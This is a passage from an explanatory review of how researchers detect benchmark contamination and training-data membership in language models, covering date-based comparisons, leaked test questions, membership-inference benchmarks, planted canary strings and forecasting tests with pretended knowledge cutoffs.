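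On average, scores were 2.19 percentage points higher after the cutoff, with a 95 percent interval from 0.61 to 3.78. All eight models improved on physics and six improved on mathematics. The interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 16 combinations of model and subject were independent, although the models answered the same questions. Newer questions may have been easier, which would have raised every model's average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial ones.

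They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the same papers, removing five important terms from each. Another model graded the answers. Three models took both tests, and the table shows how many points their scores changed after the cutoff.

| | Written questions, mathematics | Written questions, physics | Fill-in-the-blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +1.6 | +3.7 | −0.7 |
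| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.5 | +5.1 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +4.1 | +2.5 | −1.5 |

The declines are small, and Llama 4 Scout improved slightly on one of two other measures, both of which compare the wording of the answers. Three older models declined more, by 3.5 to 5.3 points, on abstracts from the RealMath papers. The contrast between the two formats is more informative than either result alone, because if newer papers had merely been easier to ask about, the effect should have appeared in both kinds of question, unless the change affected only the theorems.

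The researchers also had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems, changing the story, names and test values but keeping the algorithm that solves them. For example, a problem about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about finding two weights in a list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had both done worse on later problems in the original wording, but they showed no clear decline on the rewritten ones. The result covers only these two models because the developers had withdrawn the others. If the decline disappeared because scores on the earlier problems fell, the models had probably relied on the original wording. If it disappeared because scores on the later problems rose, o4-mini may just have made those problems clearer.

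Rewording had less effect on questions about news. The researchers turned dated entries from Wikipedia's current events pages into multiple-choice questions, then reworded each question without changing the options. The decline after the cutoff shrank from 2.65 points to 0.62 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 7.59 to 4.99 for GPT-4o mini, while GPT-4's decline of 1.04 points became a gain of 2.81. GPT-4o mini kept most of its advantage on older events, as expected if it had learned the facts and not just their wording.

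### Does rewriting hide contamination or remove its benefit?

To look for traces of the papers inside a model, Zhang and colleagues used influence functions. These estimate how the model's answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly more. The formula they used is

I(z) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where f is the log-probability of the correct answer given the question, and θ and L are again the parameters and the prediction error, here on document z. G is a matrix that approximates the curvature of the error, and the constant λ (which multiplies the identity matrix I) keeps the calculation stable. In effect, the score is high when a training step on the document would also have made the correct answer more probable.

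They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, whose training data is public, and chose 40 papers known to be in that data. For each paper, they took one fill-in-the-blank question and one question written by a model, and ranked documents from a sample of 10,000 by their influence on the answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5 percent of the fill-in-the-blank questions and in the top three for all of them. It ranked first for 17.5 percent of the model-written questions and in the top three for 25 percent.

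Some of this difference was inevitable because a fill-in-the-blank question repeats nearly the whole abstract, so it resembles its source far more closely than a written question does. But 17.5 percent is well above the one in 10,000 expected by chance, so for some of the written questions, training on the paper left a trace relevant to the answer.

The models may have benefited from training on the papers, but the benefit did not show up in the comparison by date because the questions had been rewritten. Or the papers may have been in the training data without helping with five-step problems, in which case the flat scores correctly indicate no inflation.

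The first reading remains possible because scores rose after the cutoff. If the newer questions were easier, that could have hidden a benefit of two or three points on the older ones. But the second reading seems more likely for most of the papers. Their effect on the written questions was usually too weak to detect, and a model that has read a theorem once or twice may not remember the exact bound it states. For LiveCodeBench, if the models lost their advantage because the wording changed, scores on the original questions were inflated and scores on the rewritten questions are closer to the models' real ability. Zhang and colleagues say that the lack of a decline does not rule out contamination. Deciding between the two readings would require training one model with the papers and another without them, then testing both on the written questions.

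Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026), in *ORQA*, found no decline either. Language models wrote the benchmark's 480 questions, which cover 116 occupations, from the web pages of regulators, licensing boards and professional associations. Fourteen of the 15 models tested did at least as well on questions whose source appeared after their cutoff as on earlier ones. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that memorisation is unlikely to explain the scores, but their data are weak evidence for this. They could date only 219 of the questions, and for 133 of those they used a rough date for the whole website. GPT-5.4 scored 77.8 percent on later questions and 59.3 percent on earlier ones, but the later score comes from only three questions, each answered three times.

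The benchmark's design may also have hidden a decline. It excluded any question that GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could all answer. If those models had memorised some of the older sources, this filter would have removed the questions on which memory helped most. A new web page may also repeat an old rule, which a model could have learned before its cutoff.

### Putting test questions into the training data

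Some evidence of contamination doesn't depend on dates. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have had no post-training, by giving them test questions and letting them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, including a spelling mistake in one problem, and 85 percent of a science test called OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 percent of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. HumanEval dates from 2021, long before these models, so a comparison by date would have been impossible.

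Reproducing a question proves that a model was exposed to it but does not measure how much the exposure helped. Counting every reproduced question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmark entries from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of the four models. But ERNIE could have solved some of those questions without having seen them, and it may have memorised others that it did not reproduce, so the adjusted score is not an estimate of what it would have scored without exposure.

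To measure how much contamination raises scores, researchers have to control the training data. The method that takes the least compute is to fine-tune a model on test questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of six benchmarks. It scored 10.8 points higher on average than a version trained on 15,000 clean examples. The gain ranged from 18 points on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination to zero on another competition, AMC 2023, so contamination does not always raise a score, even when a model has just trained on the answers.

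Ettinger and colleagues found the same when they ran part of Olmo 3's midtraining with and without the contaminated material. Removing it lowered scores substantially on some benchmarks, but had no effect on a set of programming problems that the model could hardly solve either way. They also removed each benchmark's practice examples, including more than 60,000 for a reading test called DROP, so some of the decline may come from losing useful practice instead of memorised answers.

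In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) varied the form, timing and amount of contamination separately. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, after removing test sentences from the data. They then continued training from saved copies of these models, with translation test items mixed in. They measured the effect in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference.

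Training on a sentence together with its translation raised the larger model's scores by up to 30 points, and its average gain was 2.5 times the smaller model's. Training on only the original or only the translation had little consistent effect. To rule out a general improvement in translation, Kocyigit and colleagues also tested the models on the following year's sentences, which were not in the training data. Scores rose by up to 26 points more on the contaminated test than on the clean one.

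These results are relevant to the dispute over papers and questions. Finding a test's source text in the training data does not by itself show that the score is inflated, because the gain may depend on seeing the question and the answer together. The comparison with translation is loose, though, since translating a sentence is very different from deriving a result from a theorem.

The effect of contamination also depended on when in training it occurred. In one German-to-English test with 100 copies of each item, an early burst of contamination raised the score by about 70 points, but only about 40 of those points remained after 100,000 further training steps. Items spread evenly through training usually had the largest effect at the end. A researcher cannot tell from a problem's publication date when in training the model saw it, or how many copies it saw. Kocyigit and colleagues ran each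 condition with only one starting point and one ordering of the data, so the size of the effect could vary in other runs.

The remaining problem is which questions end up in the training data. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, using the Hubble models, which come in pairs. The first model in each pair was trained on ordinary text, and the second was trained the same way but with test questions added. Each question was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The first model's scores closely approximate what the second would have scored on the same questions if they had not been added.

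Wei and colleagues drew sets of 500 questions, 30 percent of them contaminated, from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Without correction, the typical error was 1.8 points when the contaminated questions had appeared once, 6.4 points when they had appeared 16 times, and 13.1 points when they had appeared 64 or 256 times. When they chose heavily copied questions by difficulty instead of at random, the error was 0.5 points for easy questions, which the clean model mostly got right anyway, and 29.2 points for hard ones.

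The difficulty of the contaminated questions matters for any study that uses dates. Training on the questions people copy most adds little to the score if they are easy, but may add a lot if they are hard and famous. Dropping the contaminated questions doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining ones differ in difficulty. When hard questions were contaminated, a correction that relied mainly on dropping likely memorised questions still left an error of 22.3 points. Inserting questions into the training data at random avoids this problem without the parallel-trends assumption that difference-in-differences needs, so it can establish how much a given number of copies raises a score on average.

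These experiments can't show how much contamination raised the score of a particular commercial model, for which outsiders often have only the dates. Wei and colleagues propose that developers insert a few test questions into their own training data at random and record how often each one appears. As few as ten such questions were enough to calibrate a simple detector of memorised items, and corrections based on it reduced the error when contamination was heavy. They have tested this only with exact copies of the questions, but people on the web also paraphrase and discuss them.

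## Telling training documents from later documents

Membership inference is the attempt to determine from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular document. Comparing average scores before and after a cutoff cannot settle this. Documents in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. The people who want such a test include authors who suspect a developer of copying their books, evaluators looking for leaked test questions, and researchers checking whether unlearning has worked.

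To test a method, researchers need documents that they know were or were not in the training data. Most developers do not publish that data, so documents written after the cutoff seemed like a convenient source of text the model had not been trained on.

### Scoring a document

Most methods compute a score for a text and classify it as a training document if the score passes some threshold. The simplest score is the model's loss, its average prediction error over the text's tokens. Training on a text lowers the loss on it, so a low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. But the loss is also low on any predictable text, such as a standard software licence. Some methods correct for this by dividing the loss by the text's compressed size, or by subtracting a second model's loss on the same text.

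Researchers usually grade a method by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Suppose three members score 9, 7 and 4, and three non-members score 8, 5 and 2. There are nine ways to pair a member with a non-member, and the member scores higher in six, so the AUC is 6/9, or 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Anyone who wants to accuse a developer of copying also needs few false alarms, so many papers report the share of members a method finds when its threshold is set to wrongly flag only 5 percent, or 1 percent, of non-members.

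Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score called Min-K% Prob, which uses only the tokens that the model found least probable:

Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the k percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. Shi and colleagues settled on k = 20, so for a ten-token sentence the score is the average of two log-probabilities. If the model gave the two least probable tokens probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, the score is about −5.8. If it gave them 0.05 and 0.02, the score is about −3.5, and the sentence is more likely to have been in the training data. The reasoning is that unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives low probabilities, while training on a text makes even its oddest words more probable. *Pretraining Data Detection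 for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the method tends to misclassify unseen text as training data if the text consists of common words.

### WikiMIA

To test their score, Shi and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiMIA. Its non-members are 394 Wikipedia pages about events, all created after 1 January 2023. A model trained before then could not have read about these events, so the pages were almost certain to be non-members. The members are 394 event pages created before 2017, which the researchers assumed were in the training data because developers commonly include Wikipedia. Min-K% Prob averaged an AUC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for the best earlier method.

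They then applied the method to the disputed question of whether GPT-3 was trained on copyrighted books. They chose a threshold using excerpts from 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 books first published in 2023, and reached an AUC of 0.88. With this threshold, they tested excerpts from 100 copyrighted books in a collection called Books3. For nearly 90 percent of these books, the method flagged more than half of the excerpts as training data.

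### Separating the groups without the model

WikiMIA's later pages were unseen, but they also reflected changes in the world since the earlier pages were written. One later page describes a February 2023 referendum in southern Ethiopia, and one earlier page describes a hurricane that threatened Hawaii in 2014. A model with a 2022 cutoff would probably predict the text of the referendum page less accurately than that of the hurricane page even if it had trained on neither, because its training data would include plenty of other text about 2014.

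Two groups demonstrated the problem independently in 2024. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a bag-of-words classifier on 80 percent of the labeled WikiMIA snippets and tested it on the rest. This kind of classifier counts the words in a text and ignores their order. It reached an AUC of 0.988 on 32-token snippets without using a language model. The most useful words were years, such as 2014, 2022 and 2023.

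Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, matched or beat the best published result on all eight datasets they examined, without using the language model. On WikiMIA, their bag-of-words classifier found 94.7 percent of members at a 5 percent false alarm rate, compared with 43.2 percent for the best method that used the model. The classifier had the advantage of labelled examples, which most published methods don't use. But a rule that needed no examples, and called a snippet a member if it mentioned no date after 2022, still found 52.3 percent.

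Given these results, nobody can tell from a high AUC on WikiMIA whether a method has detected membership or age, though the results do not prove that Min-K% Prob works by detecting dates. Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten new methods evaluated on WikiMIA or on similarly collected data.

Removing the dates doesn't solve the problem. Some of the same researchers had earlier compared books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library, that went online before and after a model's release. They matched the two groups by original publication date, between 1850 and 1910, but the classifier still separated them almost perfectly because the site had changed the standard text at the start and end of its books. After they cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.889. The later uploads had fewer racial slurs and less old-fashioned typography.

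Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured how much less newer text overlaps with a training set. They used the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, and papers from the research repository arXiv, which the Pile covers up to July 2020. For each paper they calculated the 7-gram overlap, the share of its seven-word sequences that also occur in the training data. It averaged 39.3 percent for papers randomly held out of training, 22.7 percent for papers from August 2020 and 20.5 percent for papers from June 2023.

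Almost all of the fall in overlap had happened by the first month, which is too sudden for a gradual change in language. One possible reason is that five years of later papers in the training data may reuse wording from a held-out paper from 2015, while a paper from August 2020 has no later papers there. Duan and colleagues also downloaded the later papers through a different service from the one used for the Pile, although they doubt that this mattered. The AUC rose from 0.723 with the August 2020 papers to 0.795 with those from June 2023. Overlap hardly changed between those dates, so Duan and colleagues suggest that new topics, terms and dates explain much of the rise.

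They set the thresholds of four methods so that each wrongly flagged 5 percent of Wikipedia pages from after the cutoff. At the same thresholds, the methods wrongly flagged 18 to 24 percent of randomly held-out documents from the Pile. Someone who calibrates a test on later documents will therefore wrongly flag far more documents than expected. The threshold for GPT-3 also relied on new books, so the test may have flagged older books that GPT-3 never trained on. A bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of 0.914 on that book dataset, higher than the 0.88 for Min-K% Prob.

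### Whether newer benchmarks escaped

Most benchmarks that still divided documents by date had the same problem. In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) ran model-free classifiers on several recent ones. Members and non-members were even easier to tell apart in WikiMIA-24, an update with non-members from after 2024, than in the original WikiMIA. They were much better matched, though not perfectly, in a variant called WikiMIA-hard.

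| Dataset | Measure | Best published method using a model | Classifier without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (2023) | Members found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books, with non-members from 2023 on | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| WikiMIA-24 | AUC | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| WikiMIA-hard | AUC | 0.640 | 0.577 |
| Flickr photographs (VL-MIA) | AUC | 0.942 | 0.991 |

The first two rows come from Das and colleagues and the others from Emelyanov and colleagues.

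The photographs in the last row come from a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, and its non-members are pictures collected after training. Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLVLM-MIA*, also separated members from non-members using the pictures alone, with an AUC of 0.949. On a new benchmark they built with members and non-members from the same period and similar sources, existing methods fell to about 0.5.

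If a model-free classifier fails to tell two groups apart, the groups may still differ, because the classifier can only use the features its designers chose. Emelyanov and colleagues found little difference between members and non-members in LAION-MI, a set of captioned images. Their classifier used the images and found about 1 percent of members at a 1 percent false alarm rate. Das and colleagues had earlier used the captions and found 8.9 percent.

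*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to match members and non-members. It used OLMo 2's public training data to match them on vocabulary, and where possible on date and quality. A bag-of-words classifier averaged 0.50 on the matched data. The best of 18 membership methods, the loss adjusted for compressed size, averaged 0.68 and was one of the oldest. MIA-Tuner, from the same paper as WikiMIA-24, averaged 0.55.

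Some real signal therefore remains, especially for curated mathematics problems, where the better methods reached 0.74 to 0.90. But even 0.68 may be slightly too high. The researchers discarded any non-member that shared 20 percent or more of its thirteen-word sequences with the training data, but they did not filter the members this way. The remaining non-members may be unusual documents that are harder for any model to predict, and a word count would not show this.

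In a version of the benchmark without the matching, the AUC of individual methods changed by as much as 0.42. On mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC of the plain loss by 0.29 and lowered that of the compression-adjusted loss by 0.31. A mismatched benchmark can therefore make a working method look useless or a useless one look effective, so no one can correct an old result by subtracting a fixed amount.

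### Documents from just before and just after the cutoff

Meeus and colleagues proposed comparing documents from just before the cutoff with documents from just after it. Economists call this approach regression discontinuity design and use it when a rule divides people at a threshold. To study a welfare payment, for example, they compare families just below the income limit with families just above it, who should be similar in other ways. Meeus and colleagues compared arXiv papers from February 2023, the last month in the training data of a model called OpenLLaMA, with papers from March 2023. The bag-of-words AUC fell to 0.534, from 0.69 on an earlier set of papers with a wider range of dates. The membership methods also fell to about chance.

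Even papers written a month apart differ somewhat in wording. Das and colleagues found that papers from March were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting command for a computer vision conference. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and the conference's deadline was 8 March. Words typical of February were rarer. A classifier based on such words found 2.7 percent of training documents at a 1 percent false alarm rate, against 2.5 percent for the best method that used the model. Both figures are so close to chance that the remaining drift in wording matters little here, but there was also little to detect.

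Zhang, Das and colleagues, who studied whether membership inference could serve as evidence in court, raise more serious objections. The comparison covers only documents from just before the cutoff, so it can't help a newspaper that wants to know whether a model was trained on its archive. It also requires a source that publishes a lot at a steady rate, such as arXiv, with more than 10,000 new papers a month, so it doesn't work for crime novels.

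Documents from either side of the cutoff can be misclassified. Earlier comparisons of stated and measured cutoffs showed that some later text can get into the training data. Earlier text can also be missing from it. For example, a developer with an April 2023 cutoff may have last collected a particular newspaper in 2022. The newspaper's March 2023 articles would then be wrongly labeled as members, and a test on them would find nothing even if the model had trained on decades of older articles. OpenLLaMA avoids this problem because its training data is public, but the data behind most commercial models is not.

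Narrowing the gap in dates removes much of the signal along with the bias, because other websites have had little time to copy recent documents. A result near chance could mean that the method doesn't work, that the documents were never in the training data, or that the model saw them too few times to remember them.

### Random held-out documents

A developer can avoid all of this by setting aside some documents at random before training. The held-out documents differ from the rest only by chance, so any consistent difference in the model's scores must come from training. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) likens comparing training documents with documents collected later to an observational study, and training models repeatedly on randomly chosen documents to a randomised trial.

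The Pile has a random test set of this kind. Meeus and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on seven types of text from it, close to guessing. On a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, eleven membership methods scored between 0.47 and 0.54. Duan and colleagues likewise found AUCs below 0.6 for models of up to 12 billion parameters on everything except computer code. They think this is partly because the models trained on each document only about once. In separate models trained on their data up to 14 times, the AUC rose with the number of repetitions.

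Many randomly held-out documents closely resemble documents in the training data, which makes it hard to say what "unseen" means for them. Held-out code from GitHub, for example, had an average 7-gram overlap of 76.9 percent with the training set. Removing the most similar held-out documents afterwards undoes the randomisation, because the remaining documents are less typical than the training documents they are compared with. After strict filtering of this kind, the bag-of-words AUC on code rose from 0.51 to 0.86.

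*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets random non-members for models that have already been trained. Developers remove duplicates and shuffle the data before training, so documents used late in training are, on average, just like those used early. Wang and colleagues took Pythia checkpoints from step 97,000 and treated documents used before that step as members and those not yet used as non-members. Model-free classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.51, and none of six membership methods did significantly better than chance. They note that a method requiring much more compute, because it trains many comparison models, has since succeeded on pretraining data. The failures therefore show the limits of methods that use little compute, and do not mean that pretraining leaves no trace of individual documents.

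### Planted random strings

Random held-out documents show how well a method works on one model and one dataset, but they can't prove that a different company's model trained on a particular web page. Zhang and colleagues recommend planting a random string, known as a canary, to prove that.

Suppose a publisher draws one string at random from a list of 1,000 and hides it in the code of a web page. Later, the publisher measures a model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them. If the model never trained on the page, it has no reason to favour the string that the publisher happened to draw, which is equally likely to end up anywhere in the ranking. In general, the chance that the planted string comes among the best k of N candidates by luck is

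false alarm rate ≤ k/N

so a place in the top ten has at most a 1 percent chance of being a false alarm. The publisher doesn't need to know the cutoff, find comparable documents or train another model.

The argument requires that the choice of string does not affect anything else in the training data. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign the text a higher probability with "Harry Potter" in it, because it had trained on reviews, articles and fan fiction about him. A meaningless string in a page's hidden code is unlikely to affect what anyone else writes.

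The bound limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that a test will detect anything. Meeus and colleagues tested planted strings in CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. With 10 copies of each string, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.51. With 1,000 copies, it reached 0.63, and a method that compares the model's loss with a second model's reached 0.70. Publishers have to plant the strings before a developer collects the data, so the method can't help with anything already in a training set. Because the strings are unlike normal writing, the results are weak evidence of how well a model remembers an ordinary article.

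### What later documents are still good for

Post-cutoff documents are still useful when a researcher needs text the model has not seen and doesn't need it to resemble the training data. For example, they can help check claims that a model has reproduced a document. Zhang and colleagues accept that a model was trained on a document if, given a short prompt, it repeats a long and distinctive passage from the document word for word. Trying the same kind of prompt on later documents would show how often a model produces such a passage by luck or by copying from the prompt.

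Researchers can also use later documents to check how much of a method's success comes from differences in date alone. If they take two groups of documents from different months after the cutoff, the model has trained on neither, so a method that separates them must be responding to changes in the text. As with test questions, an older model that could have seen neither the supposed members nor the non-members gives another baseline. These checks matter even more for methods that test whole sets of documents, such as the one in *Excess Separability* (2026), because pooling many documents strengthens a faint difference in date as much as a faint trace of training.

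The best use of documents from after the cutoff may be to divide them at random and train the model further on one half, which turns that half into members. Both halves come from the same period and were equally new to the model beforehand, so a difference between them reflects the added training. Meeus and colleagues recommend this kind of randomised fine-tuning as a practical way to compare membership methods, but caution that the results may not carry over to pretraining.

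## Forecasts of events on either side of the cutoff

Questions about dated events directly test whether a model has learned what happened, which often matters more than whether it trained on a particular document. At the start of 2023, nobody could know whether a new country would join NATO that year, but a year later anyone could look it up. A model with a cutoff before the outcome has to predict it, while a model with a later cutoff may have learned it in training. A strong model can solve a programming or mathematics problem it has never seen, but even a skilled forecaster can't be certain about a close election a year away. A model that is confidently right about many such uncertain events has therefore probably learned how they turned out.

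Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the model gives to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 0.67 that in June 2025 a country would sign the Artemis Accords, a US-led agreement on space exploration. Its reasoning was that about one country a month had been signing. None did, so its error was (0.67 − 0)² = 0.45, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. The same model gave a probability of 1.00 that a new country would join NATO in 2023. Finland joined, so the error was 0. The model's reasoning included the fact that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified, although its instructions were to use no information from after 1 January 2023.

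### Jumps at each model's own cutoff

The researchers gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus. 201 of the questions had resolved before April 2024, the models' earliest training cutoff, and 276 resolved after January 2025, their latest. The models averaged a Brier score of 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, hardly better than answering 50 percent every time. The researchers label these as scores from runs with the instruction to ignore later events. But the gap of 0.13 is well above the average gaps they report for that condition, so the scores probably come from runs without the instruction.

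The later questions might have been harder. To check, the researchers scored the forecasts that people made on Metaculus in the first two weeks of each question. People scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, so the later questions can't have been much harder for them. But both scores are close to 0.25, so early forecasters evidently knew little about either set, and a moderate difference in difficulty would barely have shown.

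GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff. The researchers measured both increases with the instruction in place and with the models reasoning in writing before they answered. The difference in timing is evidence against another possible explanation, that questions became harder for models without becoming harder for people.

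Questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024 fell between the two cutoffs. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek scored slightly worse, with 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21. The difference-in-differences estimate of the later cutoff's benefit is therefore 0.068 + 0.02, or about 0.09. This estimate is rough because the researchers give neither an interval nor the number of questions in that quarter, and they list DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another.

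This evidence doesn't prove that the models memorized the outcomes. A model with data up to January 2025 has also trained on news from the weeks before each event, and news from November helps it answer a question about December. Training on either the outcomes or this earlier news spoils a test of forecasting.

### Asking a model to forget

Few events have happened since the newest models' cutoffs, so researchers have looked for ways to use earlier events. The easiest is to tell the model to answer as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, this instruction closed 48 percent of the gap between the two sets of questions. It closed 91 percent on business questions but only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because more is written about elections and wars.

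Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. An audit of the three models trained specifically to reason found no reference to later information in 98.8 percent of the reasoning they wrote under the instruction. Yet their remaining gap was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other six models.

Some of the remaining gap may come from how far ahead the model had to forecast, rather than from leakage. The pretended cutoff was 1 January 2023 for every question, but the earlier questions resolved within about 15 months of that date and the later ones two years or more after it. A model that used only information from before the pretended cutoff would therefore have had less relevant information for the later questions and should have done worse on them.

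*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested what this kind of instruction can hide. It used 1,667 questions of three types and averaged the results over GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

| Type of question | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fact | Who is the US president, for a model pretending it is 2022? | 82.5% |
| Changed word meaning | What does "TikTok" mean, around 2010? | 70.0% |
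| Consequence of a later event | In what year are the Tokyo Olympics, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

For facts and consequences, the model succeeded if it switched from the present-day answer to the one that fitted the earlier date. The answer to the Olympics question should be 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games to 2021. For word meanings, any shift towards the old definition counted as success. Random changes would have passed about half the time, so 70 percent is only about 20 points above chance.

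An event's consequences are hard to hide because a model learns them separately from their cause. The pandemic postponed the Olympics, closed schools and cut economic output in 2020, and many training documents report one of these without explaining why it happened. A model can avoid mentioning the pandemic and still strongly link "Tokyo" to "2021". To answer like a model from 2018, it would have to find everything that depended on the pandemic and replace it with what people expected in 2018.

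Knowledge of later events can affect a model's output in subtler ways than a wrong date. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of rating the tone of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to then might call the article optimistic, while one also trained on text about the 2008 crash might call it negative. The article contains nothing from after 2007, and telling the model to ignore later events does not change the parameters that process it.

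Reasoning models did much better on consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71 percent of them and OpenAI's o3 on about half, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were both below 21 percent. Reasoning models still showed larger gaps on the Metaculus questions, but those are a different task. A model can get the Olympics question right by recalling that the pandemic delayed the Games and then undoing the delay, so knowing what happened helps it pass. A question about whether a ceasefire will hold has no earlier answer to restore, so the model would have to work out what probability an uninformed forecaster would have given.

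Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved the results by having the model restate its pretended cutoff in one sentence and then list a few relevant facts with their years before answering. The table shows how often models chose the correct answer on the questions about consequences.

| | Instruction alone | With "Let's think step by step" | With both recall steps |
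|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

The researchers kept only questions that all three models could answer without the instruction, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier 19.2 percent. They suspect that open-ended reasoning makes the models do worse because it brings up events from after the pretended cutoff. Even with both recall steps, the models still failed on 30 to 41 percent of the questions.

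Asai and colleagues also asked Llama whether 900 historical events had occurred, with pretended cutoffs up to nine years before each event. The recall steps raised average success from 72.0 to 89.5 percent. But the right answer was always "no", so a model that had only become more likely to say "no" would also have scored higher. Testing events from before the pretended cutoff, where the right answer is "yes", would have shown whether this had happened.

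### Memory in economic and financial forecasts

This problem particularly interests economists because they normally test forecasting methods on past data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5 percent in a given quarter and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right for 97.6 percent of quarters before 2010, 98.0 percent of quarters from then until its real cutoff of October 2023, and 40 percent of quarters after that cutoff. The last figure may be based on fewer than ten quarters, but a drop from 98 percent is too large to be chance.

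They also argue that no analysis of a model's answers can recover how well it would have forecast an outcome it has already learned. A correct answer could come from skill or memory, and a wrong answer under an instruction to forget could come from a real lack of information or from imitating a worse forecaster. They raise the same objection to fine-tuning a model to forget, since this may only suppress the information rather than remove it.

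Removing names and dates from the text doesn't reliably help either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a company's earnings call transcript with all names, numbers, places and dates replaced by placeholders. The model identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from remarks about production delays, retail design centres and a change in tax law. It also identified every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

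Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, tried to measure how much a model's memory contributes to its forecasts. "Lookahead bias" is the economists' term for letting later information into a test on past data. They used Llama 3.3 70B and 91,357 news headlines about companies from 2012 to 2023. The model judged whether each headline was good, bad or neutral for the share price. In a separate query containing only the company and the next trading day's date, it had to say whether the shares rose or fell that day, or answer "unknown". The researchers' measure of recall is

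recall = P(up) + P(down)

which is close to 1 if the model commits to a direction and close to 0 if it answers "unknown". On the day after Kodak announced a government loan in July 2020, its shares rose by as much as 318 percent. Given only the company and the date, Llama put the probability of "up" at 0.9999.

When recall was 0, each step up in the model's rating of a headline, from bad to neutral or from neutral to good, went with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher. When recall was 1, the return was 0.30 points higher. The model's judgments were about twice as informative on days it seemed to remember. High recall may also mark days with bigger news, when any reader's judgment would be more informative. But the direction of the model's recall predicted returns even without a headline, and only on days with above-average recall. Memory is the most natural explanation for that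 result.

Average recall fell from 0.41 before the cutoff to less than 0.00001 in 2024. Post-training may have taught Llama to answer "unknown" about any date after its stated cutoff, so the fall is weaker evidence than it looks. The link between recall and accuracy also lost statistical significance in 2024. This was almost inevitable, since a regression needs variation in recall to detect a link, and recall hardly varied that year.

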